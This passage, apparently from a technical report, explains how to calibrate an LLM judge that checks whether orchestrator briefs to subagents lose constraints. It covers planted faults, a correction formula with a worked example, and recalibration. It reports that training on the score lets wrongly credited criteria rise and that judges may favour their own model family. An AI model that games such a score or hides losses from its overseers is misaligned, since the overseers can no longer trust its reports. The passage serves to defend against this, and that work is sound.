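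A small set of cases with known faults can show how far to trust any of these scores. Researchers plant constraints in realistic conversations and write a complete brief for each. They then damage copies of the briefs by deleting a constraint, weakening one, or adding an invented detail. They have the scorer mark intact and damaged briefs without telling it which are which, and record its detection rate for each kind of damage. The set should include some constraints that the subagent tends to ignore even with the full context, to show how often action divergence misses a fault.

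The results can correct the scorer's figures for ordinary briefs. If it detects a share s of real losses and wrongly flags a share f of intact constraints, then

true loss rate = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose the scorer catches 51 of 60 planted losses, or 85%, and wrongly flags 10% of intact constraints. If it flags 25% of the constraints in ordinary briefs, the corrected loss rate is (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) = 20%. With 60 planted losses, the true detection rate could be from 74% to 92%. That uncertainty alone puts the corrected loss rate between about 18% and 23%.

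The correction assumes that ordinary losses are as easy to detect as planted ones. A deleted sentence may be easier to notice than an orchestrator's vague paraphrase, so the set should include some briefs that orchestrators wrote during normal work, with the losses marked by people. Each pairing of orchestrator and judge also needs its own calibration, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends, because a judge may be more lenient towards models from its own family. Hossain and colleagues also suggest using trusted examples to identify errors that several judges share.

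Training an orchestrator on a score makes the score's earlier calibration unreliable. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose by 26 percentage points after the first check, so a correction calculated at the start would have been far too small by the end. Developers need to recalibrate the score with briefs from the newly trained orchestrator.
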